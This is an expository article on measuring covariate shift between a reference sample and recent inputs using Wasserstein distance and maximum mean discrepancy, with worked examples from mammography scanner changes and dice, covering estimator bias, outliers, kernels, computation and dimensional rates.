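# Measuring covariate shift with Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy: what finite samples can and cannot show

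## Covariate shift and the task of measuring it from samples

Covariate shift is a change in a predictive model's input variables, or covariates, while the relation between those inputs and the correct outputs stays the same. The problem arises because a model is trained on one dataset and then used on another. For example, a classifier trained on last year's X-rays is used on this year's, but the hospital may since have bought new machines or begun to serve different patients.

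An operator can measure how much the inputs have changed in several ways. Two common choices are the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average features of the two distributions. In practice, most of the difficulty in using either measure comes from having only some hundreds or thousands of inputs from each distribution instead of knowing the distributions themselves.

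For example, in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to detect cancer in mammograms. They used 3,221 cases from one make of scanner to set its decision threshold where sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) equals specificity (the share of healthy images it does not flag). They then applied the network with the same threshold to images from three other makes.

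### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X be the input, in this case a mammogram, and Y the label, whether the woman has cancer. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how often each kind of image turns up, and P(Y|X) describes how likely cancer is, given the image. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). The usual example is a new scanner that produces sharper or brighter images of the same breasts. Below, P denotes the input distribution behind the reference data and Q the one behind the model's recent inputs, so P and Q differ under covariate shift.

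Label shift uses the opposite factorisation, P(X,Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines it as a change in P(Y), the frequency of the labels, with P(X|Y) fixed. If the screening clinic begins to take women with symptoms, cancer becomes more common among its patients, but tumours look the same as before. Images of tumours become more frequent, so P(X) changes, and by Bayes' rule P(Y|X) generally changes with it. For example, an image pattern may be 49 times as frequent among women with cancer as among women without. A woman whose image shows this pattern has a 50% probability of cancer when the prevalence is 2%, and a 72% probability when it is 5%.

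Concept shift is a change in the relation P(Y|X), and it can happen without any change in P(X). For example, pathologists might change the criteria that separate benign from malignant lesions, so that the same image should now get a different label.

The literature disagrees on whether a change of scanner counts as covariate shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of the term and found that some contradict each other. Their own definition covers only problems in which the input causes the label, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In medical diagnosis the disease usually causes the image, so this definition would usually exclude a change of scanner. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give scanner changes a separate name,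 acquisition shift, in which the anatomy stays the same but the machine records it differently. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, count acquisition shift as a form of covariate shift.

The last usage is convenient, but it assumes that P(Y|X) is the same on both machines. That would be false if, for example, a faint grey patch meant dense tissue on one machine and a tumour on the other. If the two machines never produce the same image, the assumption cannot be checked by comparing P(Y|X) on shared images. Changing scanners in practice also rarely changes only the distribution of images. One of the three new scanners in the mammography study was in Hungary, while the reference cases came from the UK, and 1.8% of its images were positive, compared with 2.5% in the reference set.

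### Why operators watch the inputs

The most direct evidence that a model is failing is a count of its errors, which requires labels. In breast screening, the label may be a biopsy result that is not yet available when the model reads the image. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, point out that diagnoses can take days, weeks or months and that human annotators may cost too much. Software can extract labels from clinical notes instead, but the same drift may corrupt those labels.

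Waiting for labels can delay the detection of concept shift. In an experiment in *What Changed?* (2026), a detector of concept shift raised an alarm after 1,300 samples when labels came promptly, 2,300 when they came 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 samples late. The companion detector of input changes uses no labels, so the delay did not affect it.

Hospitals have begun to work this way. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) names scanner replacement among the causes of drift and describes a simulated deployment that tracked chest X-rays from a British NHS trust without diagnostic labels. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes weekly checks at the Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 radiology algorithms of its own. The checks compare image settings and patient demographics with limits from the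 development data, and a new scanner model triggers an alert. One of the clinic's algorithms, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept crashing on images from new photon-counting CT scanners because of the large image dimensions and thin slices that these scanners often produce. Checking the image headers is enough to detect a change like this, but a distance between samples of images is useful for detecting changes that nobody thought to list.

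If P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not, no statistic of the inputs can reveal the change. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, confirms this with artificial shifts. Concept shifts severely reduced the models' accuracy while the input detector stayed at its no-shift level. Label shifts barely affected accuracy, but the detector responded wherever they changed P(X) substantially.

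### The reference sample and the window

An input monitor compares a reference sample with a window of recent inputs. The reference sample is m stored inputs from P, often the validation data on which the developers set the decision threshold. The window is the n most recent inputs, from Q. When Roschewitz and colleagues simulated the gradual replacement of a mammography scanner, they used 1,200 reference cases and a running window of two weeks, which at 250 cases a week gives n = 500.

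The sample size n is easy to overstate when images are related. Each mammography screening case has four images, two of each breast, so 500 cases yield 2,000 images. But four images of one woman resemble each other and carry less information than one image from each of four women. Treating related images as independent inflates the rate of false alarms, so Roschewitz and colleagues drew and reshuffled whole examinations in their 2024 work on mammograms.

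The length of the window also matters. If a new scanner took over completely one week ago, half of a two-week window still comes from the old one, and the average of any image feature has moved only half as far as it eventually will. A one-week window would follow the change faster but contain half as many cases. In *What Changed?*, the delay before detection was roughly one window.

### Estimation, testing and consequence

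"Has the data drifted?" can mean several things, and the answers need not agree.

To measure how far Q is from P, we use samples to estimate the population distance, which is the true distance between the two distributions.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) treats shift detection as a test of whether Q differs from P at all. The test starts from the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal and rejects it if the samples are too different for it to be credible. The answer is yes or no, and the operator chooses the false alarm rate in advance.

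Without further assumptions, a distance between P and Q cannot show whether the difference between them harms the model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if the model's expected loss, its average penalty for errors, rises too far above its level under normal conditions. This loss depends on Y, which the distance does not include.

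The mammography case shows that an operator can learn little about harm from knowing only that a shift exists. All three new scanners changed the images. Roschewitz and colleagues scored the network by Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). The index was 0.599 on one scanner, 0.644 on another and 0.295 on the third. It rose to 0.651 on the third scanner after the researchers realigned the network's scores with those of the reference set. The network could still rank suspicious images above harmless ones on that scanner, but the scores had shifted relative to its threshold.

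The measured harm from a shift also depends on the performance metric. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures only how well a classifier ranks cases, and it held up on all three scanners, including the one where performance at the chosen threshold had collapsed. Kore and colleagues detected the arrival of COVID-19 in a hospital group's chest X-rays while the classifier's average AUROC stayed nearly flat. The ranking had not suffered, but a misplaced threshold could have gone unnoticed because it would not have changed the AUROC.

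### Bias, variance and the no-shift baseline

If you roll a fair die 60 times and then roll it another 60 times, the histograms of the two sets of rolls will almost never match.

As a simple distance, take the squared difference between the two shares of each face and add up the six results. The population distance is zero, because there is only one die. The plug-in estimate is the distance between the two samples, computed as if they were the distributions themselves. It is positive whenever the histograms differ at all. If the true shares are pᵢ and qᵢ, and the samples contain m and n rolls, its average over many repetitions is

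Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² + Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m + Σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/n

The first term is the population distance. The other two come from chance variation in each sample, and because the differences are squared, positive and negative errors cannot cancel. For the fair die with 60 rolls in each sample, these two terms add up to 5/6 × (1/60 + 1/60), or about 0.028. This is the no-shift baseline, the value an estimate takes on average when P and Q are equal.

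Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true value, here 0.028 − 0 = 0.028. Variance measures how much the estimate scatters around its own average across repetitions. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.018 here.

If the second die is instead loaded, so that it shows a six 25% of the time and every other face 15%, the difference would matter to a gambler, but the population distance is only 0.0083. That is less than a third of the no-shift baseline. The plug-in estimate averages 0.036, half a standard deviation above the average for two runs of the fair die, so a single reading of 0.036 is poor evidence for or against a shift. Subtracting the baseline would remove nearly all of the bias but none of the scatter, whereas more rolls reduce both. With 6,000 rolls of each die, the baseline falls to 0.0003 and the estimate for the loaded die averages 0.0086,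 so the two cases are easy to distinguish.

Samples of mammograms are harder to compare than samples of dice rolls, because in practice no two mammograms are identical pixel for pixel. A histogram with one bin per image would show complete disagreement between any two samples, even from the same machine on the same day. A usable distance must take account of how near one image is to another. The Wasserstein distance and MMD both do so, in different ways, but each has its own no-shift baseline or scatter that must be allowed for.

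### Too few inputs, and too many

Small windows make identical distributions look different. An alarm set at a distance of 0.02 is sensible for thousands of dice rolls, but with 60 rolls in each sample it goes off about six times in ten even though the die has not changed. A screening clinic with a fixed alarm level has the same problem. When fewer women attend during a holiday week, the window contains fewer images, and the plug-in distance tends to rise even if the distribution of images stays the same.

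A proper test controls false alarms by adjusting its threshold to the sample size, but with too few samples it can miss real shifts. Kore and colleagues raised the proportion of men among chest X-ray patients in steps and tested for the change. The p-value is the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed, and the usual cut-off is 0.05. With 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1, while with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 at an increase of 40%. A large radiology provider collects 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one takes months. The number of images needed also depends on the method. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), detection generally improved with larger windows of images, but one detector did well at the smallest size while another needed many more images.

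Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because they make trivial differences statistically significant. Suppose a scanner update brightens mammograms by 0.05 standard deviations, which no radiologist would notice. With samples of m and n cases, chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary by about √(1/m + 1/n) standard deviations. With 500 cases in each sample, the true difference is 0.8 times this noise and usually goes undetected. With 50,000 in each, the same difference is 7.9 times the noise, far beyond the conventional significance threshold of 1.96.

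This happens with real data that people assume is unshifted. Researchers commonly treat the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as draws from one distribution. Rabanser and colleagues compared the sixes in the two sets and obtained a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The training sixes lean slightly to the right. The difference is real, but when the researchers checked, they found that it did not harm the classifier.

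A longer window helps only up to a point, because the reference sample also contributes noise. With m fixed at 1,200 cases, even an infinitely long window leaves noise of √(1/1,200), or 0.029 standard deviations. The brightness change from the scanner update is 1.7 times that, which is below the threshold of 1.96. To detect a change this small reliably, an operator has to enlarge the reference sample.

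## The two distances defined and compared

Both distances account for how near inputs are to one another. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, and MMD scores the similarity of pairs of inputs.

A reference sample of {0, 1, 2} and a window of {1, 2, 6} are enough to show how both distances work. Each number might be the average brightness of one image.

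### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to fill a ditch from a pile of sand with the least work. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, start from this problem and replace the sand with probability. Monge required everything at one spot to go to a single destination, which is too strict for samples. A reference sample of 1,200 cases puts 1/1,200 of the probability on each case, and a window of 500 puts 1/500 on each. Each case in the window must therefore receive the probability of 2.4 reference cases, so some reference cases have to be split. In 1942 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich relaxed the problem to allow splitting.

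Kantorovich's version uses couplings. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution for a pair (X, Y) in which X on its own has distribution P and Y on its own has distribution Q. It is a transport plan, because it specifies how much probability travels from each x to each y. The Wasserstein distances measure the cost of the cheapest plan:

W1(P,Q) = min E‖X − Y‖

W2(P,Q) = min √(E‖X − Y‖²)

Here E is the average, ‖X − Y‖ is the straight-line distance between the two points, and the minimum is over all couplings. W1 requires P and Q to have a finite mean distance from the origin, and W2 requires them to have a finite mean squared distance. Both are metrics, meaning that they are symmetric, obey the triangle inequality, and are zero only if P = Q. W1 is never larger than W2.

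If the two samples have the same size, some one-to-one matching is always optimal, so splitting brings no advantage. For the six points, an optimal matching pairs 0 with 1, 1 with 2, and 2 with 6. The distances are 1, 1 and 4, so W1 = 6/3 = 2. Their squares are 1, 1 and 16, so W2² = 18/3 = 6 and W2 is about 2.45.

Another plan leaves 1 and 2 where they are and moves 0 to 6. Its average distance is also 2, so the two plans tie under W1. Its average squared distance is 36/3 = 12, twice that of the first plan, so W2 favours several shorter moves over one long one.

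### Shortcuts in one dimension and for Gaussians

On a line, the best plan matches the points in sorted order. If x < x′ are in the reference sample and y < y′ are in the window, matching them crosswise (x with y′ and x′ with y) raises the total squared distance by 2(x′ − x)(y′ − y), which is positive. With unsquared distances, a crossing can leave the total unchanged, as in the six-point example, but never lowers it.

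For distributions in general, sorting means matching quantiles. Let F_P(t) be the share of P at or below t, and F_P⁻¹(u) the value at which that share reaches u. Then

Wp(P,Q)^p = ∫₀¹ |F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u)|^p du

with p = 1 or 2. The formula also covers samples of unequal size. W1 has an even simpler form, the area between the two cumulative curves:

W1(P,Q) = ∫ |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| dt

In the example the two curves are exactly 1/3 apart all the way from 0 to 6, so the area is again 2.

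In two or more dimensions points have no natural order, and no general formula exists. Gaussian distributions are an exception. If P has mean m₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁, and Q has m₂ and Σ₂, then

W2² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose that brightness follows a Gaussian distribution, and that a new scanner raises its mean from 100 to 104 and its standard deviation from 10 to 13. Then W2² = 16 + 9 = 25, and W2 = 5.

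For any two distributions, W2² equals the squared distance between their means plus the W2² that remains after both are centred on zero. In the six-point example, the means are 1 and 3, which contributes 4. The centred samples, {−1, 0, 1} and {−2, −1, 3}, contribute the other 2. An operator can therefore calculate how much of W2² comes from a shift in the mean.

Practitioners sometimes apply the Gaussian formula to data that are not Gaussian. The result is a lower bound on W2², as Peyré and Cuturi (2018) note in *Computational Optimal Transport*. For the six points, the bound is 5.81, close to the true value of 6. But the bound is zero whenever the two distributions have equal means and covariances, even if they differ in other ways.

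### The dual form of W1

W1 has an equivalent definition that does not mention transport at all:

W1(P,Q) = max (E f(Y) − E f(X)), over all 1-Lipschitz functions f

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than the distance between its inputs, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖. On a line, its slope stays between −1 and 1. W1 is the largest possible difference between such a function's average over Q and its average over P.

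Half of the proof takes one line. For any coupling and any 1-Lipschitz function f, E f(Y) − E f(X) is the average of f(Y) − f(X), which cannot exceed the average of ‖X − Y‖. The largest difference in expectations over all such f is therefore at most the smallest average distance over all couplings. Chewi and colleagues prove the harder half, that the two are equal.

A plan is therefore optimal if some 1-Lipschitz function has a gap equal to the plan's average distance. In the example, f(x) = x averages 3 over the window and 1 over the reference sample, a gap of 2. The sorted matching also moves points an average distance of 2, so no plan can move them less and no 1-Lipschitz function can have a larger gap. If a model's loss is Lipschitz, the dual form limits how much a shift can raise the average loss.

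The dual of W2 uses two functions, which Peyré and Cuturi explain as prices. A company wants to ship goods from warehouses to factories, and a haulier offers to do it for a collection fee f(x) at each warehouse x and a delivery fee g(y) at each factory y. The company will not overpay as long as f(x) + g(y) never exceeds its own cost of shipping from x to y. Under that condition, the haulier's highest possible total bill equals the cost of the company's cheapest shipping plan. For W2², the shipping cost is ‖x − y‖².

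### Kernels, mean embeddings and MMD

MMD begins with a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets the scale on which similarity fades. With σ = 1, points that are 1 apart score 0.607, points 2 apart score 0.135, and points 6 apart score 0.000000015.

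For a fixed x, k(x, ·) is a function of the second argument. With the Gaussian kernel, this function is a bump centred on x. Weighted sums of these functions, together with the limits of such sums, make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of k. "Hilbert space" means that the functions in it have lengths and angles, as arrows do. The inner product of k(x, ·) and k(y, ·) is k(x, y), so a sum Σ aᵢk(xᵢ, ·) has squared length ΣΣ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). Since a squared length can't be negative, the kernel must be positive definite, which means that this double sum is never negative. It follows from the definition of the inner product that any function f in the space has inner product f(x) with k(x, ·), which is why the space is called "reproducing".

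The mean embedding of P is the average bump, μ_P = E k(X, ·). Its value at a point t is the average similarity between t and an input from P, so for a sample it looks like a smoothed histogram. The MMD is the length of the difference between two mean embeddings:

MMD(P,Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, derive this from a definition that closely resembles the dual form of W1:

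MMD(P,Q) = max (E f(X) − E f(Y)), over all f in the space with ‖f‖ ≤ 1

The functions with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 form the unit ball of the space. By the reproducing property, the average of f over P is the inner product of f with μ_P, so the gap between its averages over P and Q is the inner product of f with μ_P − μ_Q. Within the unit ball, this gap is largest when f has norm 1 and points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q, and it then equals ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

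The function that achieves the maximum, called the witness function, is proportional to μ_P(t) − μ_Q(t), so it is positive where the reference distribution has more mass and negative where the window has more. Gretton and colleagues plotted it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. It was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. An operator can use the witness function to find which inputs have become more or less common.

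Nobody has to search through functions to compute the MMD. Expanding the squared length gives three averages of the kernel:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

where X′ and Y′ are independent copies of X and Y. In words, it is the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between them.

For two samples, the plug-in estimate replaces each term with an average over all pairs, including each point paired with itself. These self-pairs bias the estimate upwards, and an unbiased version leaves them out. In the six-point example, the reference sample has nine ordered pairs, of which three are self-pairs, four are 1 apart and two are 2 apart. With σ = 1, their average similarity is (3 + 4 × 0.6065 + 2 × 0.1353)/9 = 0.6330. The same calculation gives 0.4682 within the window and 0.4395 between the two samples. So MMD² = 0.6330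 + 0.4682 − 2 × 0.4395 = 0.222, and the MMD is about 0.471.

There is a quicker way to the same number. The points 1 and 2 appear in both samples with equal weight, so their bumps cancel in μ_P − μ_Q. What remains is a third of the bump at 0 minus a third of the bump at 6, and

MMD² = (k(0,0) + k(6,6) − 2k(0,6))/9 = (2/9)(1 − e⁻¹⁸)

### Characteristic kernels

Not every kernel yields a proper distance. With k(x, y) = xy, the MMD is the difference between the two means, which is 2 for the six points but 0 between {0, 1, 2} and {1, 1, 1}. A polynomial kernel of degree two also accounts for the variance. However, Gretton and colleagues point out that it cannot separate distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. It would give a distance of zero between the Gaussian and Laplace distributions above.

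A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. With such a kernel, the MMD is zero only if P = Q, so any shift, however subtle, makes the population MMD positive. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic in any number of dimensions.

This guarantee applies only to the population distance, and it sets no lower limit on how small the MMD can be for a shift that matters to the operator. A positive but tiny distance can be hidden by sampling variation in a window of 500 cases.

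### Integral probability metrics

The dual forms of W1 and the MMD differ only in which functions f they allow. Statisticians call any distance of this kind an integral probability metric:

D(P,Q) = max |E f(X) − E f(Y)|, over all f in a chosen class

W1 compares P and Q over the class of 1-Lipschitz functions, and the MMD compares them over the unit ball of the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A richer class can reveal more kinds of difference between P and Q, but it also contains more functions that happen to fit the noise in two finite samples. Gretton and colleagues say the class should be rich enough that the distance is zero only when P = Q, but restrictive enough that sample estimates converge quickly.

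W2 is not an integral probability metric. Suppose all the probability sits on two points a distance D apart, and a share ε of it moves from one to the other. For a fixed function f, the gap between averages is ε times the difference between f's values at the two points, so any integral probability metric must be proportional to ε. W1 is εD, as required, but W2 is √ε · D. If 1% of the images move by 10 units, W1 is 0.1 and W2 is 1. W2 is therefore much more responsive than W1 when a few inputs move a long way.

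The energy distance, which statisticians developed separately, turns out to be an MMD. Its square is

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

which is the three-term formula with the kernel k(x, y) = −‖x − y‖. This kernel is positive definite only for weights that add up to zero, but that is enough, since the weights in P − Q always do. In one dimension the energy distance is also a close relative of W1. W1 is the area between the two cumulative curves, and the squared energy distance is twice the integral of their squared difference. For the six points that makes 2 × 6 × (1/3)² = 1.33.

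### KL divergence and total variation

Total variation and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are also common ways to compare distributions, but both are awkward for samples of continuous data.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It too is an integral probability metric, and its class contains every function with values between 0 and 1. These functions may jump, so if the reference sample and the window have no image in common, one function can equal 1 on every reference image and 0 on every image in the window. The total variation between the two samples is then 1, the maximum, even if the window contains the reference images with one grey level added. Chewi and colleagues describe the same flaw in terms of transport. Total variation is the smallest share of probability that must be moved to turn P into Q, regardless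 of how far it moves.

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over inputs from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. It is infinite if P assigns probability to any point where Q assigns none, which happens at nearly every point when P and Q are two samples of mammograms. For the six points it is infinite in both directions, because 0 appears only in the reference sample and 6 appears only in the window.

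One can first smooth the samples into densities or sort them into bins, but the result of smoothing depends on how much one smooths, and almost all bins stay empty when the data have many dimensions. Even for smooth densities, the KL divergence does not measure how far apart they are. Two Gaussians with means 1 apart have a KL divergence of 50 if both standard deviations are 0.1 and 5,000 if both are 0.01, while W2 is 1 in both cases.

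### Outliers and saturation

Now let the last point of the window vary, while the other five stay where they are.

| Last point of the window | W1 | W2 | MMD² (Gaussian, σ = 1) | Squared energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.087 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.192 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.220 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.45 | 0.222 | 1.33 |
| 60 | 20 | 33.5 | 0.222 | 13.3 |

When the point moves from 6 to 60, W1 becomes ten times as large and W2 almost fourteen times, while MMD² rises by about three billionths. This happens because W1 uses 1-Lipschitz functions, which can keep increasing across the whole range of the data, while MMD uses functions in the unit ball of the Gaussian kernel, which stay between −1 and 1. Once the point is a few bandwidths away from the rest, moving it further barely changes MMD².

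The saturated value is 2/9. The formula for dice gives the same number, since the shares of 0 and 6 each differ by 1/3 and (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/9. The two values agree because the squared distance between histograms is itself an MMD², with a kernel that is 1 for identical points and 0 for all others. A Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is much smaller than the gaps between points behaves in nearly the same way, so it loses the information about how near the points are to each other.

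A wider bandwidth delays saturation but makes MMD² less sensitive to small displacements. With σ = 60, MMD² is 0.087 when the last point is at 60, but only 0.001 when it is at 6. Peyré and Cuturi advise matching the bandwidth to the typical distance between observations, and add that a Gaussian kernel is poorly suited to data that are dense in some regions and sparse in others. The energy distance avoids the problem because it has no bandwidth, and in the table its square grows in proportion to the outlier's position.

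Whether sensitivity to outliers is desirable depends on what the operator wants to know. Suppose a faulty export gives one image in a window of 500 a brightness 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. This file adds about 2 standard deviations to W1 and by itself produces a W2 of about 45. It would hide the effect of a scanner update that brightens every image by 0.05 standard deviations. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel changes by at most √2/500, or about 0.003, whatever the file contains. I expect most operators would want a separate check on each input to catch broken files, so that they can use the distance to measure changes in the distribution.

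If a scanner's calibration drifts further each week, W1 keeps rising with the drift, while the MMD levels off once the images have moved by about three bandwidths. After that, the MMD still shows that the images have changed, but not whether the change is getting worse.

### Units

W1 and W2 have the same units as the data. If the six numbers are in millimetres, W1 is 2 mm, and converting them to centimetres makes it 0.2 cm. An alarm level set for one unit has to be converted before it can be used with the other.

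The MMD with a Gaussian kernel has no units, but it depends on the scale of the data relative to the bandwidth σ. If the operator converts the six points to centimetres but not σ, MMD² drops from 0.222 to 0.037 although the images are the same.

When inputs have several features, the choice of units also determines how much each feature counts. Suppose an input consists of a patient's age in years and the thickness of the compressed breast in metres. A difference of one year then counts as much as a difference of one metre, so thickness has almost no effect on either distance. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the reference sample removes the dependence on units, but it means choosing to count one standard deviation of age as much as one of thickness.

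### The cost of computing each distance

In one dimension, W1 and W2 require only sorting, which takes time proportional to n log n for n points.

In more than one dimension, exact transport is solved as a linear program. With 1,200 reference cases and a window of 500, the plan is a table of 600,000 entries, each giving the probability moved from one reference case to one window case. Every row must add up to 1/1,200 and every column to 1/500. At least one optimal plan has at most 1,699 nonzero entries, one fewer than the total number of cases.

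The usual algorithm, the network simplex, exploits this sparsity. It starts from any sparse plan that satisfies the totals and sets collection and delivery fees that add up to the cost of each route in use. It then looks for an unused route that costs less than its two fees combined. If it finds one, it sends as much probability as possible along that route, adjusts the flow on other routes to keep the totals right, and recalculates the fees. When no such route remains, the plan is optimal. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) notes that the Python library POT uses a variant of this method.

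For two samples of n points each, the best versions take time proportional to n³ multiplied by logarithmic factors, according to *A Network Simplex Framework For Discrete Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026). Under this worst-case bound, doubling both samples makes the computation a little more than eight times as long. The Sinkhorn algorithm reduces the cubic running time, according to *Optimal Transport for Network Comparison* (2026), but it solves a slightly different problem, with an added term that spreads the plan over more routes.

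The MMD needs one kernel value for each pair of points, so its computing time grows with (m + n)², and doubling both samples quadruples it. A reference sample of 1,200 cases and a window of 500 give about 1.4 million distinct pairs. About half of these lie within the reference sample, so a monitor can compute their average once and reuse it for every new window. Gretton and colleagues also give a version whose computing time grows only with m + n. It needs more data to reach the same accuracy, so it suits an operator who has plenty of inputs and little computing time.

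## How sample size and dimension inflate the Wasserstein estimate

The plug-in Wasserstein distance, like the histogram distance for dice, is positive even when P and Q are equal. This no-shift baseline depends on the number of samples and, even more, on the number of dimensions.

### Samples of a single point

In the simplest case, each sample contains one input. The only possible transport plan moves X to Y, so the squared W2 between the samples is ‖X − Y‖². In each dimension, X and Y are independent draws with the same mean and variance, and their squared difference averages twice that variance. Adding up the dimensions gives

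E W2² = 2 × (total variance of P)

where the total variance is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. For a standard Gaussian in 10 dimensions the average is 20, and in 100 dimensions it is 200. The true distance is zero in both cases, so a larger distance in a higher-dimensional representation need not mean more drift.

Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, use this case to show that the error does not shrink as P and Q get closer. If Q is a copy of P whose mean has moved by a distance δ, only the part of the squared W2 that comes from the means changes, so the estimate averages the baseline plus δ². In the 10-dimensional example, a shift of 1 raises the average from 20 to 21.

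Larger samples lower the baseline because there are more ways to match their points. With n points in each sample, a random matching would still give 20 on average, but the optimal plan is the matching that gives the lowest value. With continuous data, that value can't be zero because the two samples have no point in common.

The plug-in estimate also errs upwards on average when P and Q differ. By the dual form, W1(P,Q) is the largest gap between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages over P and Q. Take a function that attains this gap. The gap between its averages over the two samples has expected value W1(P,Q). The plug-in estimate is the largest sample gap over all 1-Lipschitz functions, so it is at least as large as the gap for this one function, and its average is therefore at least W1(P,Q).

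### The baseline in one dimension

In one dimension, W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves this from the fact that the distance between two points is the length of the interval of thresholds t between them. We can therefore calculate W1 one threshold at a time, by comparing the share of each sample at or below t.

Suppose P = Q, and let F(t) be the true share at or below t. In a sample of m points the observed share has variance F(t)(1 − F(t))/m, like a percentage in an opinion poll. The difference between the shares in the two samples has mean zero and variance F(t)(1 − F(t))(1/m + 1/n). In large samples this difference is roughly Gaussian, and the absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean zero averages √(2/π), or 0.80, times its standard deviation. Adding up over all thresholds gives

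E W1 ≈ √(2/π) · √(1/m + 1/n) · ∫ √(F(t)(1 − F(t))) dt

For a standard normal distribution, the integral is 1.615, computed numerically. When m = n, the baseline is therefore about 1.82/√n, which is 0.18 at n = 100 and 0.018 at n = 10,000.

At n = 1, the formula gives 1.82, but two independent standard normal draws are on average 2/√π, or 1.13, apart. The formula is too high because the Gaussian approximation fails at thresholds with only one or two sample points beyond them. Such thresholds matter much less at n = 100, where the formula overstates the baseline by less than 5%.

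*Nonparametric Inference Based on Expected Order Statistics* (2026) shows, without a Gaussian approximation, that the average W1 between a sample of n points and the distribution it was drawn from is at most the same integral divided by √n. This bound is useful only if the tails are thin enough for the integral to be finite. If the share of inputs beyond t falls only as fast as 1/t², the integral is infinite, and the baseline shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

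A monitor might track the average brightness of each mammogram, comparing a window of 500 cases with 1,200 reference cases. If brightness follows a normal distribution, the baseline, which is the average plug-in estimate of W1 when there is no shift, is about 0.07 standard deviations. If a scanner update then brightens every image by 0.05 standard deviations, the true W1 is 0.05, but a similar calculation gives an average estimate of about 0.08. That is 60% above the true value but only 0.01 above the baseline.

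An infinitely large reference sample would lower the baseline only from 0.07 to 0.058, because most of the noise comes from the 500 cases in the window.

### Rates in higher dimensions

For more than one dimension, Chewi and colleagues consider distributions on the unit cube, where each of the d features lies between 0 and 1. They prove that the average W1 between P and a sample of n points is at most a constant times √d times one of the following rates:

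| Dimension d | Rate | Value at n = 1,000 | Value at n = 1,000,000 | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 0.03 | 0.001 | 4 times |
| 2 | (log n/n)^(1/2) | 0.08 | 0.004 | about 5 times |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 8 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1,024 times |
| 50 | n^(−1/50) | 0.87 | 0.76 | 10¹⁵ times |

In three or more dimensions, the error shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data. In 10 dimensions, going from a thousand points to a million only roughly halves the error. At 250 cases a week, the screening clinic would need about 77 years to collect a million cases.

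These rates extend to two samples by the triangle inequality. The plug-in estimate differs from the true distance by at most the distance from the reference sample to P plus the distance from the window to Q. The smaller sample contributes the larger term, so in three or more dimensions the error is of order min(m, n)^(−1/d). If the window stays short, storing more reference images soon stops reducing the error.

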